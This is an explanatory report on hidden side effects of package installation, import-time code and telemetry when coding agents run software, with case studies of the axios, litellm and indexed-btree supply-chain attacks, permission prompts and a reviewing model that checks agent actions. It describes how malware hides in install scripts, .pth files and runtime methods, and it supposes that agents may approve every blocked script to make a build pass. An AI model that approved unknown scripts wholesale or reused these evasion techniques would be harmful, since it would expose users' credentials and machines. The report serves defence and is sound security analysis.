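# Hidden Side Effects of Libraries, Package Installs and Telemetry in Agent-Written Code

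## What runs when an agent installs, imports and executes code

A coding agent is a language model that writes code and runs commands in a loop until it has completed a task. To fix a bug, draw a chart or analyse a spreadsheet, it typically writes a short program, runs it, reads the output and corrects any mistakes. Most of the code that runs along the way comes from packages, which are bundles of code that other people have published for reuse. A package can do more than the agent's program calls for. Its code may run during installation, as soon as a program loads it, or in the background while the program works. It may also contact a server or change a shared system. Someone who reads only the agent's program won't see these effects, many of which are harmless and deliberate, though a few are attacks.

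### The model and its harness

The model produces only text. A program around it, the harness, executes its commands, returns the results and enforces permissions. *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) counts a program as a harness only if it has four parts: a loop in which the model reasons, acts and observes; tools for reading and changing things outside the model; some way of managing the text the model sees; and at least one control that does not depend on the model obeying it. In Anthropic's glossary for its coding agent, Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it.

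*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) divides the tools for working with files into two kinds. Built-in tools read, write and search files, and the harness can check every call because it implements them itself. The shell tool can pass any command to the operating system's command line, and agents use it to install packages and run programs. A harness can compare a command with a list of patterns before running it, but an install command looks much the same whether the package is harmless or not.

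### A twelve-line example

Suppose a user has a file of customer reviews, each with a label for favourable or unfavourable, and asks an agent to train a small text classifier, meaning a model that assigns the right label to new reviews. The agent runs one command:

```
# INSTALLATION
pip install "transformers[torch]" datasets
```

Then it writes and runs twelve lines of Python (not counting the comments):

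```python
# IMPORT
from datasets import load_dataset
from transformers import AutoModelForSequenceClassification, AutoTokenizer, Trainer, TrainingArguments

# EXECUTION
name = "distilbert-base-uncased"
data = load_dataset("csv", data_files="reviews.csv")["train"].train_test_split(test_size=0.2)
tokenizer = AutoTokenizer.from_pretrained(name)
data = data.map(lambda rows: tokenizer(rows["text"], truncation=True), batched=True)
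model = AutoModelForSequenceClassification.from_pretrained(name, num_labels=2)
args = TrainingArguments(output_dir="out", num_train_epochs=1)
trainer = Trainer(model=model, args=args, train_dataset=data["train"],
                  eval_dataset=data["test"], processing_class=tokenizer)
trainer.train()
print(trainer.evaluate())
```

Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, publishes both packages. After the imports, the program picks a small pretrained language model by name, reads the reviews and sets a fifth aside. It converts the text into the numeric form the model needs, trains the model for one pass through the data, and prints a score for the reviews set aside. A reviewer who knows some Python could check all this in a couple of minutes.

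### What the install command brings in

The package manager `pip` downloads packages from a registry, a server that holds published packages. Python's usual registry is PyPI. In JavaScript, npm is the name of both the package manager and its registry. *The Design Space of Lockfiles Across Package Managers* (Gamage, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) describes the ordinary procedure. A developer lists the packages a project needs in a specification file, often called a manifest. The package manager then finds compatible versions of those packages and of every package they depend on, directly or indirectly, and downloads them all.

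The packages a developer lists are direct dependencies. The rest are transitive dependencies, which the installer adds because another package needs them. In the example, `[torch]` requests optional dependencies for `transformers`, including the PyTorch library, which does the numerical work and has dependencies of its own.

Vangala, Adibifar and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)*, gave the same 100 programming tasks to three coding agents and counted the packages in the 300 resulting projects. Projects typically declared 3 packages but needed an average of 37 at runtime, and the average expansion was 13.5-fold. For Python, the count covers the packages that a running program loaded, but for JavaScript and Java it covers the whole dependency tree that the package manager resolved, some of which may never have run. Newer models would probably not change the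 expansion much, since it depends mainly on how people build packages.

The installed version of a package can also vary. A developer can name one exact version (pinning), allow a range, or name none, in which case the package manager usually takes the latest compatible one. Gamage and colleagues show a JavaScript project that specified `^11.1.0` for a parsing library, which permits any later version below 12, and installed 11.1.1. The command in the classifier example names no versions and creates no lockfile, a generated file that records the exact version of every installed package. The same twelve lines can therefore run different code on a fresh machine a month later.

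A lockfile closes that gap. npm's documentation page *package-lock.json* describes a file that records the exact tree of packages, so that later installations reproduce it, and a fingerprint of each package's contents. The file also flags any package with an install script, which is code from the package that the package manager runs during installation. Apart from that flag, the file contains nothing about what the packages' code does.

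### Three moments at which package code can run

At installation, `pip` downloads each package and unpacks it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Malicious Third-Party Dependencies* (Ladisa, Sahin and colleagues, 2023) explains that the next step depends on the package's form. A prebuilt Python package can be installed without running any of its code, but a source package must be built on the user's machine, and `pip` executes the package's own setup file in the process. Other package managers have different rules, which can change. GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announced npm version 12 in July 2026. Since that version, npm runs dependencies' install scripts only if the user has allowed them.

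Python executes a module the first time a program imports it, even though the import line looks like a declaration of what the program needs. According to *Python Import as an Execution Boundary* (Chen and Li, 2026), this execution includes the module's top-level statements, the package's initialisation file, and any further modules that these import. All of this code runs before the program calls any function.

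Chen and Li also define import as ending where going any further takes an explicit call to the package. In the example, that point is the call to `load_dataset`, since the line before it only stores a name. Packages often postpone loading some of their parts until a program needs them. Under this rule, a module that loads halfway through `trainer.train()` belongs to execution, because the agent's own call triggered the loading.

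The remaining code runs during execution. The agent's program calls functions that call other functions in packages the program never mentions. Any of these functions can start a background task that keeps running alongside the visible work.

Ladisa and colleagues use only two phases, installation and runtime, and count import as part of runtime. Treating import separately is more useful for someone reviewing an agent's code, because even a careful reading of the function calls can miss everything that happens before the first one. Of the 846 malicious Python packages in *An Empirical Study of Malicious Code In PyPI Ecosystem* (2023), 580 acted at installation, 161 at import and 105 at execution. In nearly nine out of ten, the harmful code could therefore act before the victim's program had called any function. These packages had already been caught, and attackers have reasons to prefer an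 early trigger, so the proportions don't show when harmless hidden effects occur.

### What makes a side effect hidden

In programming, a function has a side effect if it does anything observable besides taking its inputs and returning a result. For example, a function that returns a sorted copy of a list has a side effect only if it does something more, such as writing a line to a log file. Side effects in this sense are common and are usually the purpose of the program. The classifier, for instance, would be useless if it never displayed its score.

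A hidden side effect is a change made or a message sent outside the running program that is not the purpose of any call or command in the agent's own code. That code includes the commands the agent types as well as the programs it writes. If the agent calls a function named `upload`, the upload is therefore not hidden, even though the data is sent from deep inside a library.

A script that sends a request to a weather service, with the service's address written in the code, contacts an outside server. This effect is not hidden, because anyone reading the script can see the line that makes the request.

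Suppose an agent's script calls a charting library to draw a chart, and the library also reports to its maker that it was used. Programmers call these reports telemetry. The report is a hidden side effect because nothing in the agent's code mentions it. "Hidden" doesn't imply dishonesty, so the term applies even if the maker describes the reporting in full on its website.

A test suite that writes a cache file is harder to classify. The Python test runner pytest normally leaves a small folder in the project that records which tests failed last time. Nothing in the command `pytest` refers to this folder, and it remains after the program ends, so creating it strictly meets the definition of a hidden side effect. But the folder is local, and anyone can delete it without loss. It makes sense to classify the effect as hidden but local, and to assess separately how much damage it can do.

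Local effects can be large. Zhong and colleagues built 11 tasks in which a routine command had a destructive effect that the command did not reveal. In one task, a test runner's clean-up step deleted the project's fixtures, the sample data that tests rely on. Claude Code, Copilot and Gemini all ran the command, and the files were deleted. Codex asked the user for permission to run it outside its sandbox (an environment that limits which files, networks and processes a program can reach), but the prompt showed only the command, not the deletion it would cause.

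### Where the effects come from

An effect's timing is independent of its origin. A package's maker may intend an effect and document it, as with some telemetry. The effect may also be an unintended defect, or someone may have published or altered the package to steal or do damage. Chen and Li strictly separate defects from malice. They study only legitimate packages, and they count a flaw as a defect even if an attacker could exploit it. A few effects don't fit any of these categories well, such as one that the maker intends but never documents.

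A side effect alone rarely shows whether the maker intended it as a feature, made a mistake or meant harm. In another task that Zhong and colleagues built, a deployment script copied the source files to a new folder and then deleted the originals. They ran Claude Code on a filesystem that gave it a list of all file changes after each command. The agent noted the deletion and took it for normal deployment behaviour. The list would have been the same whatever the maker's intent. The remedy does depend on the origin. A maker may provide a setting that turns off a documented effect, but a defect needs a repair and a malicious package has to be removed.

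### What changes when an agent does it

A person who typed the same command and the same twelve lines would run the same code. Hidden side effects are much older than coding agents, but agents change the setting in which they occur.

One change is that an agent moves quickly from one action to the next. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes an agent chaining dozens of actions together, and Zhong and colleagues describe sessions of hundreds of steps. The user can interrupt at any point but has little reason to do so between the installation and the import. Someone who installs an unfamiliar package by hand has a chance to look it up first.

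Harnesses have traditionally filled this gap with prompts that ask the user to approve a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that these prompts work: users approved 97% of them, and 25% of interactive sessions started with them switched off. In August 2026, Anthropic began to make it the default for a second model to review the agent's actions in place of the user. In Anthropic's test of its own product with 1,053 paid testers, people caught a plainly dangerous command 13.6% of the time, and the reviewing model blocked 89%. By contrast, an install command for an ordinary-looking package gives a person or a model very little to object to.

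The rules for that second model do treat packages as a risk. By default, Anthropic permits the agent to install dependencies that a project's lockfile or manifest already declares. A fuller text of the rule, published by the software developer Simon Willison, excludes package names that the agent chose itself, citing supply-chain risk. The agent in the classifier example chose both of its packages, so under that wording the reviewing model would have to judge the command. Claude Code's request for review includes the user's messages, the project's instructions and most of the agent's actions, according to Anthropic's documentation, but not the contents of the package.

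These effects matter more because agents that work on a user's own computer generally run with that user's privileges, as does every package they load. Code in the process can often find ambient credentials, which are keys and logins that nobody gave it. Zhong and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which an agent builds a project with a malicious dependency. The approval prompt shows a routine build command, but the dependency's script reads the key the user needs to log in to other machines. The agent may see only the command's printed output.

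Finally, an agent may keep what it wrote. Claude Code, for example, can store a workflow as a skill, a file of instructions that the agent loads whenever a task seems to call for it. If the classifier program becomes part of a skill, every later use repeats the import and the execution. On a fresh machine, it also repeats the installation, with whatever versions are in the registry at that time.

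## Scripts that run during package installation

Until July 2026, `npm install` could by default run code from any package in the dependency tree. When an agent installs one package, a script in that package or one of its dependencies may do more than install it, even before any program uses the library. npm has since changed its default, but older versions remain in use, and several other package managers also run package code during installation.

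### The steps of an npm installation

When an agent runs `npm install axios` to add a popular library for making web requests, npm first works out which versions to install, using the project's manifest (`package.json`) and the lockfile if there is one. According to *Practical Automated Detection of Malicious npm Packages* (2022), npm then takes each package, installs its dependencies, downloads the package as a compressed archive, unpacks it, and runs any installation scripts.

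An installation script is a shell command that the package's author has put in the package's own `package.json`. A typical entry looks like this:

```json
"scripts": {
  "postinstall": "node setup.js"
}
```

Here npm would run a file called `setup.js` from the package. A package from the registry can have three such scripts, which npm runs in the order `preinstall`, `install`, `postinstall`. The name `preinstall` is misleading. According to npm's *scripts* documentation, `npm ci`, which installs exactly what the lockfile records, runs all three after putting the packages on disk.

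npm passes the command to the system's shell, so a script can start any program, not only JavaScript. It begins in its package's folder, but npm also gives it the path of the folder where the user typed the command, which makes the user's project easy to find. It has the full privileges of whoever started the installation. Since version 7, npm has run these scripts in the background and shown their output only if the user adds `--foreground-scripts`. An agent that reads the terminal therefore usually sees how many packages npm added, and little about what their scripts did.

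A package can also trigger a build without listing any script. Some packages contain C or C++ code, which a tool called node-gyp compiles into a module that JavaScript programs can load. If a package has a `binding.gyp` file, which holds the build instructions, and no `install` or `preinstall` script, npm runs `node-gyp rebuild` by default. *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default* (Gooding, 2026) describes several waves of malicious packages that used a small `binding.gyp` file to run code during installation. Scanners that checked only the `preinstall` and `postinstall` fields missed them.

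### Python, Rust and Go

Python's `pip` runs a package's code during installation only if it has to build the package from a source distribution, and it has no equivalent of `postinstall`. Ladisa and colleagues show that this code can sit at the top level of the setup file, which runs like any other Python program, or in a custom version of a standard step such as `install`, which the setup file can define. If a suitable wheel (the prebuilt form of a package) exists, `pip` installs that instead, and the option `--only-binary :all:` makes `pip` refuse source distributions.

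A package with compiled parts needs a separate wheel for each kind of machine, so the same command can run no package code on an ordinary laptop but start a long source build on an unusual one. The review classifier's packages probably all have wheels for common machines, in which case its install command runs no package code there. Stéphane Robert's blog comparison of package managers notes that since 22 July 2026 PyPI has refused new files for any release more than fourteen days old. This could make source builds slightly more frequent, because maintainers can no longer add a wheel for a new version of Python to an old release. The effect should be small, since PyPI's analysis found friction for 56 of the 15,000 most downloaded projects.

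Rust libraries normally arrive as source code, and Rust's package manager, Cargo, compiles them on the user's machine. A library may include a build script, which Cargo compiles and runs before compiling the library. Ladisa and colleagues put these scripts in the same class as Python's setup file. Cargo runs the script during the build rather than the download, but a single `cargo build` usually does both.

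Go by design has no scripts that run during package installation. According to The Go Blog, an explicit security goal of the toolchain is that neither fetching nor building code lets that code execute, even if it is malicious. A harmful Go package can act only once someone runs the program or its tests.

These differences show up in recorded attacks. *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (2020), an early study of malicious packages in several languages, found that 56% of them acted on installation, 43% when a program ran and 1% during tests. All the malicious Ruby packages in the collection acted at runtime, which the study attributed to Ruby having no install-time logic. But Ladisa and colleagues later showed that a Ruby package can run code during installation through the file that configures its compiled extensions, a method the attackers in that sample hadn't used.

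### What legitimate scripts do

npm's own advice to package authors is to avoid install scripts almost entirely. Its documentation accepts only one valid use for `install` and `preinstall`, which is compiling code that has to be compiled on the target machine. Authors have used them more freely than that.

*RIP post/preinstall scripts* (2026), an article from the security company Semgrep, lists the common uses of install scripts. The password library `bcrypt` and the database library `sqlite3` compile C++ code for the user's platform. Puppeteer, a library for controlling a web browser, downloads a full copy of Chromium, which takes up hundreds of megabytes and doesn't belong in the npm registry. Other packages generate configuration files or patch their dependencies.

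Some projects use a script to set up Git hooks, small programs that the version-control system Git runs at moments such as just before a commit. In *Agent Approval Laundering*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Claude Code install the dependencies of Vite, a widely used tool for building websites. The approval prompt showed the exact install command. After approval, the package manager ran a `postinstall` script, which started a tool named simple-git-hooks. The effect is benign and Vite's developers want it, but it changes what later commands do, because a hook can run at every commit. A user could not tell this from the words `install --frozen-lockfile`.

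A script can also tell the package's maker that someone has installed the package. npm evidently expects some users to object, since its documentation's example of a package whose scripts a user might block is an invented one called `telemetry-pkg`.

### How many packages have install scripts

The usual estimate is that 2.2% of npm packages have an install script. It comes from *What are Weak Links in the npm Supply Chain?* (Zahan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021), which used the manifests of 1.63 million packages collected on 7 June 2021. After excluding about 136,000 unsuitable packages, such as deprecated ones that no other package used, it found install scripts in 33,249 of the rest. The search matched any script with "install" in its name, which would include uninstall scripts, so the true share may have been slightly lower. No newer count of the whole registry seems to exist. *How Effective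 Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) still cites 2.2%, and Semgrep repeats the number, adding that it has probably not changed much.

The 2.2% of packages with install scripts can still affect a large share of installations. Some of the most popular packages have them. OpenSourceMalware's *The Pros and Cons of NPM v12's Security Improvements* (2026) lists the build tool esbuild, with 200 million downloads a week, and the image library sharp, with 60 million. Dependencies also make it more likely that an installation includes a package with a script. The 2026 detector study cites a figure that the average npm package implicitly trusts 79 others. If those 79 were drawn at random from the registry, the chance that at least one had an install script would be 1 − 0.978⁷⁹, or about 83%. Real dependency trees aren't random draws, so this calculation is only an illustration.

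Install scripts were far more common in malicious packages. Zahan and colleagues obtained the manifests of 3,635 packages that npm had removed as malicious, and 93.9% had at least one install script. They could read the harmful command in 485 cases because it was in the manifest itself. Of those packages, 344 sent data such as the machine's name or the user's login keys to an outside server, and 115 downloaded another program.

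An install script is nevertheless poor evidence that a package is malicious. The same researchers searched the 33,249 live packages for suspicious terms, such as the names of download tools and password files, and found 74 matches, 63 of them benign. They searched only the commands in the manifest, so they would have missed a harmful file run by an innocent-looking command like `node setup.js`.

### The axios compromise of March 2026

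On 31 March 2026 an attacker published two malicious versions of axios from the lead maintainer's npm account. Version 1.14.1 belonged to the current release series, and 0.30.4 belonged to an older one that many projects still used. Meenakshi S L and Raj (2026), of the security company Endor Labs, report that the two releases were 39 minutes apart. Most accounts put axios's weekly downloads between 83 and 101 million, but Datadog Security Labs' *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT* (2026) gives "over 3 million".

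Reading the library's source code would not have revealed the attack. Veracode's *Breaking Down the Axios Supply Chain Attack* compared axios 1.14.1 with its legitimate predecessor and found all 85 source files identical. Only `package.json` differed, where one new line added a dependency called `plain-crypto-js`.

The new dependency imitated crypto-js, a well-known cryptography library. SafeDep's *axios Compromised* reproduces the dependency's manifest, whose author and repository fields pointed to the real project. The manifest also had a `postinstall` entry that ran a file called `setup.js`, as in the harmless-looking example above. The attacker had prepared the package the day before. According to SOCRadar, another security company, a clean version appeared at 05:57 UTC on 30 March to give the package some history, and a malicious version followed at 23:59.

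The source files of axios were unchanged, so they never loaded `plain-crypto-js`, but npm still installed it as a transitive dependency and ran its script. The script fetched a Windows, macOS or Linux version of a remote access trojan, a program that gives an attacker control of the machine. It then deleted itself and replaced the package's manifest with a clean one. The United Nations University (UNU) warned that neither npm's audit command nor a manual look at the installed folder would reveal the compromise afterwards. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) points out that a tool that checks packages after installation can only report code that has already run, and therefore proposes a check in the agent's harness before the install command starts.

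According to Datadog's timeline, the attack was live from 00:21 UTC until npm removed the releases at 03:25 UTC. Semgrep reports that the first infection came 89 seconds after publication, as automated pipelines and editor extensions picked up the latest version.

The attacker's route into the account took longer to establish. On the day of the attack, Willison (2026) wrote in *Supply Chain Attack on Axios Pulls Malicious Dependency from npm* that a leaked long-lived npm token looked like the cause, and noted that the malicious versions had no matching release on GitHub. The maintainer, whom Solar Designer (2026) quoted on a security mailing list, described a deception in which the attacker used a fake Slack workspace and a video meeting to take over the maintainer's computer. Both explanations could be true, since whoever controls a computer can usually copy the tokens on it.

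An agent that ran `npm install axios` during those three hours would have received version 1.14.1. So would an agent that set up a project with no lockfile and a manifest that allowed `^1.14.0`. If the project had a lockfile from the day before, `npm ci` would have installed the clean version. The agent could have written the same program in all three cases.

### What npm 12 changed

GitHub, which owns npm, released npm 12 on 8 July 2026. As GitHub (2026) had announced in June, dependencies' `preinstall`, `install` and `postinstall` scripts and the automatic node-gyp build now need the project's approval. npm 12 also refuses dependencies that come directly from a Git repository or from a web address outside the registry, unless the user opts in. Before this restriction on Git, a Git dependency could include a configuration file that replaced the Git program with another one, which npm would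 then run even if the user had switched all scripts off.

npm was late to this. By the registry's own timestamps, which Robert checked, the rival package manager pnpm turned dependency scripts off by default on 7 January 2025, eighteen months earlier. Bun, another rival, runs scripts only from packages on a list of trusted dependencies, and Semgrep notes that newer versions of Yarn block them in one of their modes.

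Permissions in npm 12 live in a field of the project's `package.json`:

```json
"allowScripts": {
  "sharp@0.34.5": true,
  "esbuild": true,
  "telemetry-pkg": false
}
```

The first line lets one exact version of sharp run its scripts. The second covers every version of esbuild, including future ones. The third is a denial, which overrides any approval. Developers can edit the list by hand or run `npm approve-scripts`, which writes the exact version by default, according to npm's documentation. The list is stored in the project manifest, so it can't cover packages that a user installs for the whole machine or runs once with `npx` without adding them to a project. Those cases need a command-line option or a user-level setting.

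npm skips any script that hasn't been approved, prints a warning and completes the installation. Gooding points out that a package with compiled parts fails later, when a program tries to load a module that was never built. Teams that prefer an immediate failure can turn on the `strict-allow-scripts` setting.

Under these defaults, the axios attack as carried out would have failed on most machines, because `plain-crypto-js` was a day old and hardly any project could have approved it beforehand.

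npm 12 blocks only dependencies' scripts, so a project's own `postinstall` still runs. An agent that downloads an unfamiliar repository and runs `npm install` inside it can therefore execute whatever script the repository's author put there. Approved packages also run their scripts at every fresh installation. New versions of npm spread more slowly because npm comes bundled with Node.js, the program that runs JavaScript outside a browser. ApostropheCMS's *npm v12 and install scripts (allowScripts)*, a guide from the makers of a website-building system, explains that Node.js releases up to version 26 come with npm 11. Later versions of npm 11 warn about unapproved scripts but still run them. In July, Gooding reported that the npm team hoped to bring version 12 to Node 24 and 26.

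On 11 July 2026, three days after npm 12 was released, a malicious version of jscrambler, a tool for protecting JavaScript code, appeared on npm with a `preinstall` script that stole cloud credentials and the configuration files of AI coding tools. SC Media's *Jscrambler npm package version 8.14.0 contained a malicious infostealer* (2026) describes an ordinary `preinstall` script, which npm 12 skips unless the user has approved it, although it also reports that the attack bypassed npm's recent security improvements. The people at risk were more likely those with an older npm or a standing approval for jscrambler.

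### Whether users and agents will approve everything

Blocking install scripts protects only users who leave them blocked, and OpenSourceMalware predicts that many won't. It expects developers to approve a blocked script when their build breaks, and to do so without looking by the third time. It cites Microsoft's code editor, VS Code, as a precedent. In January 2026 Microsoft stopped the editor from automatically running task files that come with a project. Attackers kept using these files because many developers had turned the feature back on and other tools had enabled it. The article doesn't estimate how many developers did so. Anthropic's finding that Claude Code users approve nearly all permission prompts is consistent with the prediction, although it is harder to pay attention to a prompt that appears dozens of times a day than to a list edited now and then.

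The tools make blanket approval easy. `npm approve-scripts --all` accepts every pending script, and *npm v12 Lifecycle Script Limits*, from the security company Checkmarx, warns that the command doesn't show which scripts those are. pnpm has an equivalent option, and its command's design may encourage agents to use it. Without arguments, the command needs an interactive terminal, which agents often lack, so they have to name packages or pass `--all`. Socket's *allow-scripts-bot* page describes a tool that automates approval for npm. It scans the installed packages, separates familiar scripts from suspicious ones by pattern, and adds the familiar ones directly to the approval list.

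The default will probably help anyway. Users have few decisions to make. ApostropheCMS's starter projects, for example, need a list of seven packages and come with it filled in. A user who approves scripts only when something breaks will approve sharp or `sqlite3`, which don't work without their compiled parts, but would have had no such reason to approve `plain-crypto-js`, because axios worked without it. Malicious scripts usually do nothing that the program needs. Even a hurried user keeps this protection by approving one package at a time, but loses it by typing `--all`.

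Approval lists give weaker protection against packages that are already on them. ApostropheCMS advises projects to approve trusted build tools by name, for all future versions, because an approval for one exact version lapses with every update. This is practical, but an attacker who takes over an approved tool can still run code at installation. EconoTimes' *Compromised npm packages account for most exposure in study* (2026) reports an analysis by the data company Databricks of about 5,400 malicious npm packages from December 2025 to October 2026. Legitimate packages that attackers had taken over made up 7% of them but more than 99% of the recorded downloads. A download doesn't always lead to an infection, and most of these packages won't have been on anyone's approval list. Still, the popularity that leads projects to trust certain build tools also makes those tools attractive targets.

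Nobody seems to have measured how often coding agents approve install scripts. An agent may be inclined to approve them because its task is typically to make the build pass, and npm's warning, which the agent will read, includes the command that allows the blocked script. But an agent can also read the script in seconds, which few people bother to do. It has to read the script to know what it does, because npm's list of pending scripts gives the command each package would run, such as `node setup.js`, without showing which files that command touches or which servers it contacts. A useful experiment would give agents a project with one script that the build needs and one that it doesn't, and count how often they approve both.

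When an agent approves a package's install scripts, the command appears in the session and a new line appears in `package.json`, where a reviewer can question it. Before npm 12 there was no such line. The line shows which package may run code, but not what the code does.

Attackers can also avoid install scripts. Checkmarx and OpenSourceMalware both expect them to move their code into the library itself, where it runs as soon as a program loads the package and no approval list applies. The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Package indexed-btree Hid Its Loader in Runtime Code Before Removal* (2026) reported such a case in September, involving a package that had recorded millions of downloads and used no install script.

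## Code that runs when a library is imported

Importing a Python library immediately runs some of its code, even if the package manager ran nothing during installation. According to Chen and Li, this code can read files, use the network, start other processes, load compiled libraries and change settings that the rest of the program depends on.

### What Python does at an import line

The review classifier begins with `from datasets import load_dataset`. Python searches a list of folders for `datasets`, creates an empty module, enters it in a table of loaded modules, and runs the package's initialisation file, `__init__.py`, from top to bottom. The program can use the name `load_dataset` only after that file has run. *PEP 810* (Galindo Salgado, Méndez Bravo and colleagues, 2025), a proposal to change how imports work, points out that Python can't run just part of a file. A program that needs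 one function therefore runs all the top-level code in the file that defines it.

Any `import` line in that file starts the same procedure for another module. If a module is in a package, Python runs the package's initialisation file first, so `import reports.charts.bar` runs the files for `reports` and `reports.charts` before `bar`. Galindo Salgado and colleagues describe command-line tools that load dozens of modules and take several seconds just to print their help text. When a later line imports the same module again, Python finds it in the table and runs nothing. But the table lasts only as long as the process, so an agent that runs each script in a new process repeats all of this every time.

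The following invented library shows which statements run at import and which wait:

```python
# weather/__init__.py
import os
from . import stations                       # runs weather/stations.py

CACHE = open("weather.cache", "a")           # runs: creates a file

class Forecast:
    folder = os.getcwd()                     # runs: part of the class body

    def fetch(self):
        return download(self.folder)         # waits for a call to fetch()

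def connect(key=os.getenv("WEATHER_KEY")):   # runs: reads a key
    return login(key)                        # waits for a call to connect()
```

A program that contains only the line `import weather` creates a file and reads a secret key. Python runs a class body when it defines the class, and evaluates a function's default values when it defines the function. It also runs decorators at definition time. These are lines starting with `@` that pass a new function or class to another function, often to add it to a list.

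Chen and Li found the default-value pattern in a real package, scitex-genai. Its constructor, the function that sets up a new object, had the user's key for an AI service as a default value, so Python read this ambient credential as soon as the file was imported. Nothing suggests bad intent. The developers treated it as a bug because the program ignored any later change to the key, and they fixed it by reading the key in the constructor's body instead.

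### Plugins and compiled modules

Some programs load packages that no `import` line mentions. A package can declare in its metadata that it is a plugin for another program, which can search the installed packages for these declarations and load the plugins it finds. Chen and Li give the example of xonsh, a command-line shell written in Python. While loading, xonsh looked for plugins to Pygments, a library that colours source code, and one broken plugin from an unrelated package could stop the search. The code that an import runs can therefore depend on which other packages are installed, even if the program and its libraries stay the same.

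Many packages also include compiled modules, written in a language such as C. Python loads the machine code and calls its initialisation function, which can access files and the network just like any other code in the process. A prebuilt package usually contains only the compiled form of these modules, so their source code can't be read in the installed folder. PyTorch, which the classifier needs, consists largely of such code.

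### Startup files that need no import

A package's code can run even if the program imports nothing. When Python starts, it loads the standard `site` module, which looks among the installed packages for files ending in `.pth`. These files are mainly used to add folders to the list that Python searches for modules. But Python also executes any line in them that starts with `import`, which it does for backward compatibility, according to the *site — Site-specific configuration hook* documentation. *PEP 829* (Warsaw, 2026) adds that more statements can follow on the same line after a semicolon, so one line can hold an entire program.

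These lines run every time Python starts, whether or not anything uses the package. An agent that types `python -c "print(1)"` runs them all. The `-S` option turns this off, but it also stops Python from adding the folder of installed packages to its search path, so it is impractical for most programs.

There are good reasons to run code this early. Coverage.py, a tool that measures which lines of a program its tests run, uses a `.pth` file to start itself in every Python process that the tests launch. In the discussion of *PEP 829*, Coverage.py's developer wanted to stop shipping "a suspicious .pth file" and use an environment variable instead.

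In March 2026 an attacker used the mechanism in litellm, a library that lets programs call many companies' language models in the same way. Willison (2026), in *24th March 2026*, compares two malicious releases that stole credentials. In version 1.82.7 the harmful code was in one of the library's own modules, so it ran only when a program imported that module. In version 1.82.8 the code was in a `.pth` file. FutureSearch (2026), which investigated the attack, dates this release to 10:52 UTC on 24 March and notes that the project's GitHub page had no matching version.

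PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes the malware as running on install. More precisely, code in a `.pth` file runs the next time Python starts, which is usually within seconds when an agent has just installed a library. Setting `pip` to refuse source packages doesn't protect against this, because a prebuilt package can also contain a `.pth` file. PyPI traces the attack to a token exposed through a compromised dependency, the security scanner Trivy.

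A mistake by the attacker helped reveal the theft. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* describes how a developer installed a plugin that brought in litellm as a transitive dependency, and the computer soon ran out of memory. The malicious code started a new Python process, which read the same `.pth` file and started another, and so on. Without that error, the developer would have had little reason to look for a package they had not chosen to install.

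Python has begun to replace the `import` lines in `.pth` files because, according to its release notes, it is difficult to know exactly what those files run. Version 3.15, released on 9 October 2026, introduced `.start` files, in which each line names one function for Python to call at startup. The old `import` lines still work in 3.15 unless the package also has a matching `.start` file, and Python will ignore them from version 3.18.

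*PEP 829* makes startup code easier to find but doesn't prevent it. A reviewer can list the `.start` files and look up the functions they name instead of decoding a long line of text. Python's Steering Council, which decides on changes to the language, asked for the proposal to acknowledge that a malicious package can still run code at startup. Warsaw expects the new format to allow rules about which packages may run startup code, but the proposal leaves those rules to future work.

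### JavaScript modules

JavaScript works much like Python here. When a program first loads a module, Node.js runs the module's top-level code and loads its dependencies. Somewhat less happens automatically than in Python, because JavaScript evaluates a function's default values at each call and Node.js has no counterpart to `.pth` files. If npm has blocked a package's install scripts and no program loads the package, its code does not run.

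Loading a malicious library can be enough to run its code. OpenSourceMalware analysed a malicious npm package called checkout-mobile-bnpl, which presented itself as a toolkit for adding payments to mobile apps. It had the expected methods, but none did anything useful. The last line of its main file loaded a helper file, which started running immediately. A program that loaded the package would therefore run the malicious code even if it never called any of the package's methods.

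### The indexed-btree campaign

An attacker can also wait until a program uses the library. The npm package indexed-btree imitated sorted-btree, a legitimate library for keeping entries in sorted order. According to The Hacker News, its harmful code was in `set()`, the method that stores an entry, rather than in an install script. Importing indexed-btree therefore did no damage by itself, but almost any program that needed the library would call `set()`. Once called, the malware collected details about the machine, fetched more code, and then deleted its own files and the trigger in the library.

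The campaign included at least ten other packages. OSV's *MAL-2026-6193* (2026), an entry in a public database of vulnerable and malicious packages, describes a closely related package called ordered-btree, published in June. Its malicious code apparently ran only when a program stored an entry under one particular key. A scanner that installed the package, imported it and called `set()` with a different key would have recorded nothing unusual.

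The restrictions on install scripts would not have stopped indexed-btree, and Checkmarx, which analysed the package, presents it as evidence that attackers are adapting to them. The dates make this uncertain, because the package first appeared on 18 June 2026, nearly three weeks before npm 12 was released, although GitHub also announced the change that month. The technique also predates the restrictions, since many of the malicious packages in *Backstabber's Knife Collection* already used it in 2020.

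The scale of the harm is also unclear. The package's millions of downloads are a poor measure of it, because automated systems account for many npm downloads and installing the package without using it was harmless. The campaign may have earned its operators 109 ETH (about €231,000 in cryptocurrency).

### What the ImportMine study counted

Chen and Li's ImportMine study provides the most detailed evidence on what goes wrong when people import legitimate Python packages. They drew on the development histories of PyPI projects and on public advisories about known security vulnerabilities.

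The researchers identified 113,622 code repositories with activity in the previous six months and were able to examine three years of changes in 110,165 of them. A search for terms related to imports found 1.6 million candidate changes. Automatic filters reduced these to 16,673, which the researchers reviewed by hand. They counted a case as a bug only if the evidence linked an import to a faulty effect and to the fix that removed it. This left 1,429 bugs in 1,302 repositories.

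Two-thirds of the bugs, 945, were circular imports, in which module A imports module B and B imports A before A has finished loading. Python has already entered A in its table of loaded modules, so B receives a partly loaded A, and the program fails if B needs something A has not yet defined.

Of the 1,429 bugs, 1,347 took effect while Python was initialising a module or package. Chen and Li classed 1,314 of these (97.6%) as bugs that stopped or disrupted the program. In the other 33, the import used or changed a power available to the process, such as access to files, the network, credentials or security settings.

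| How the import triggered the bug | Bugs | Bugs that used such a power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top-level code in a module | 865 | 14 |
| A package's initialisation file | 459 | 6 |
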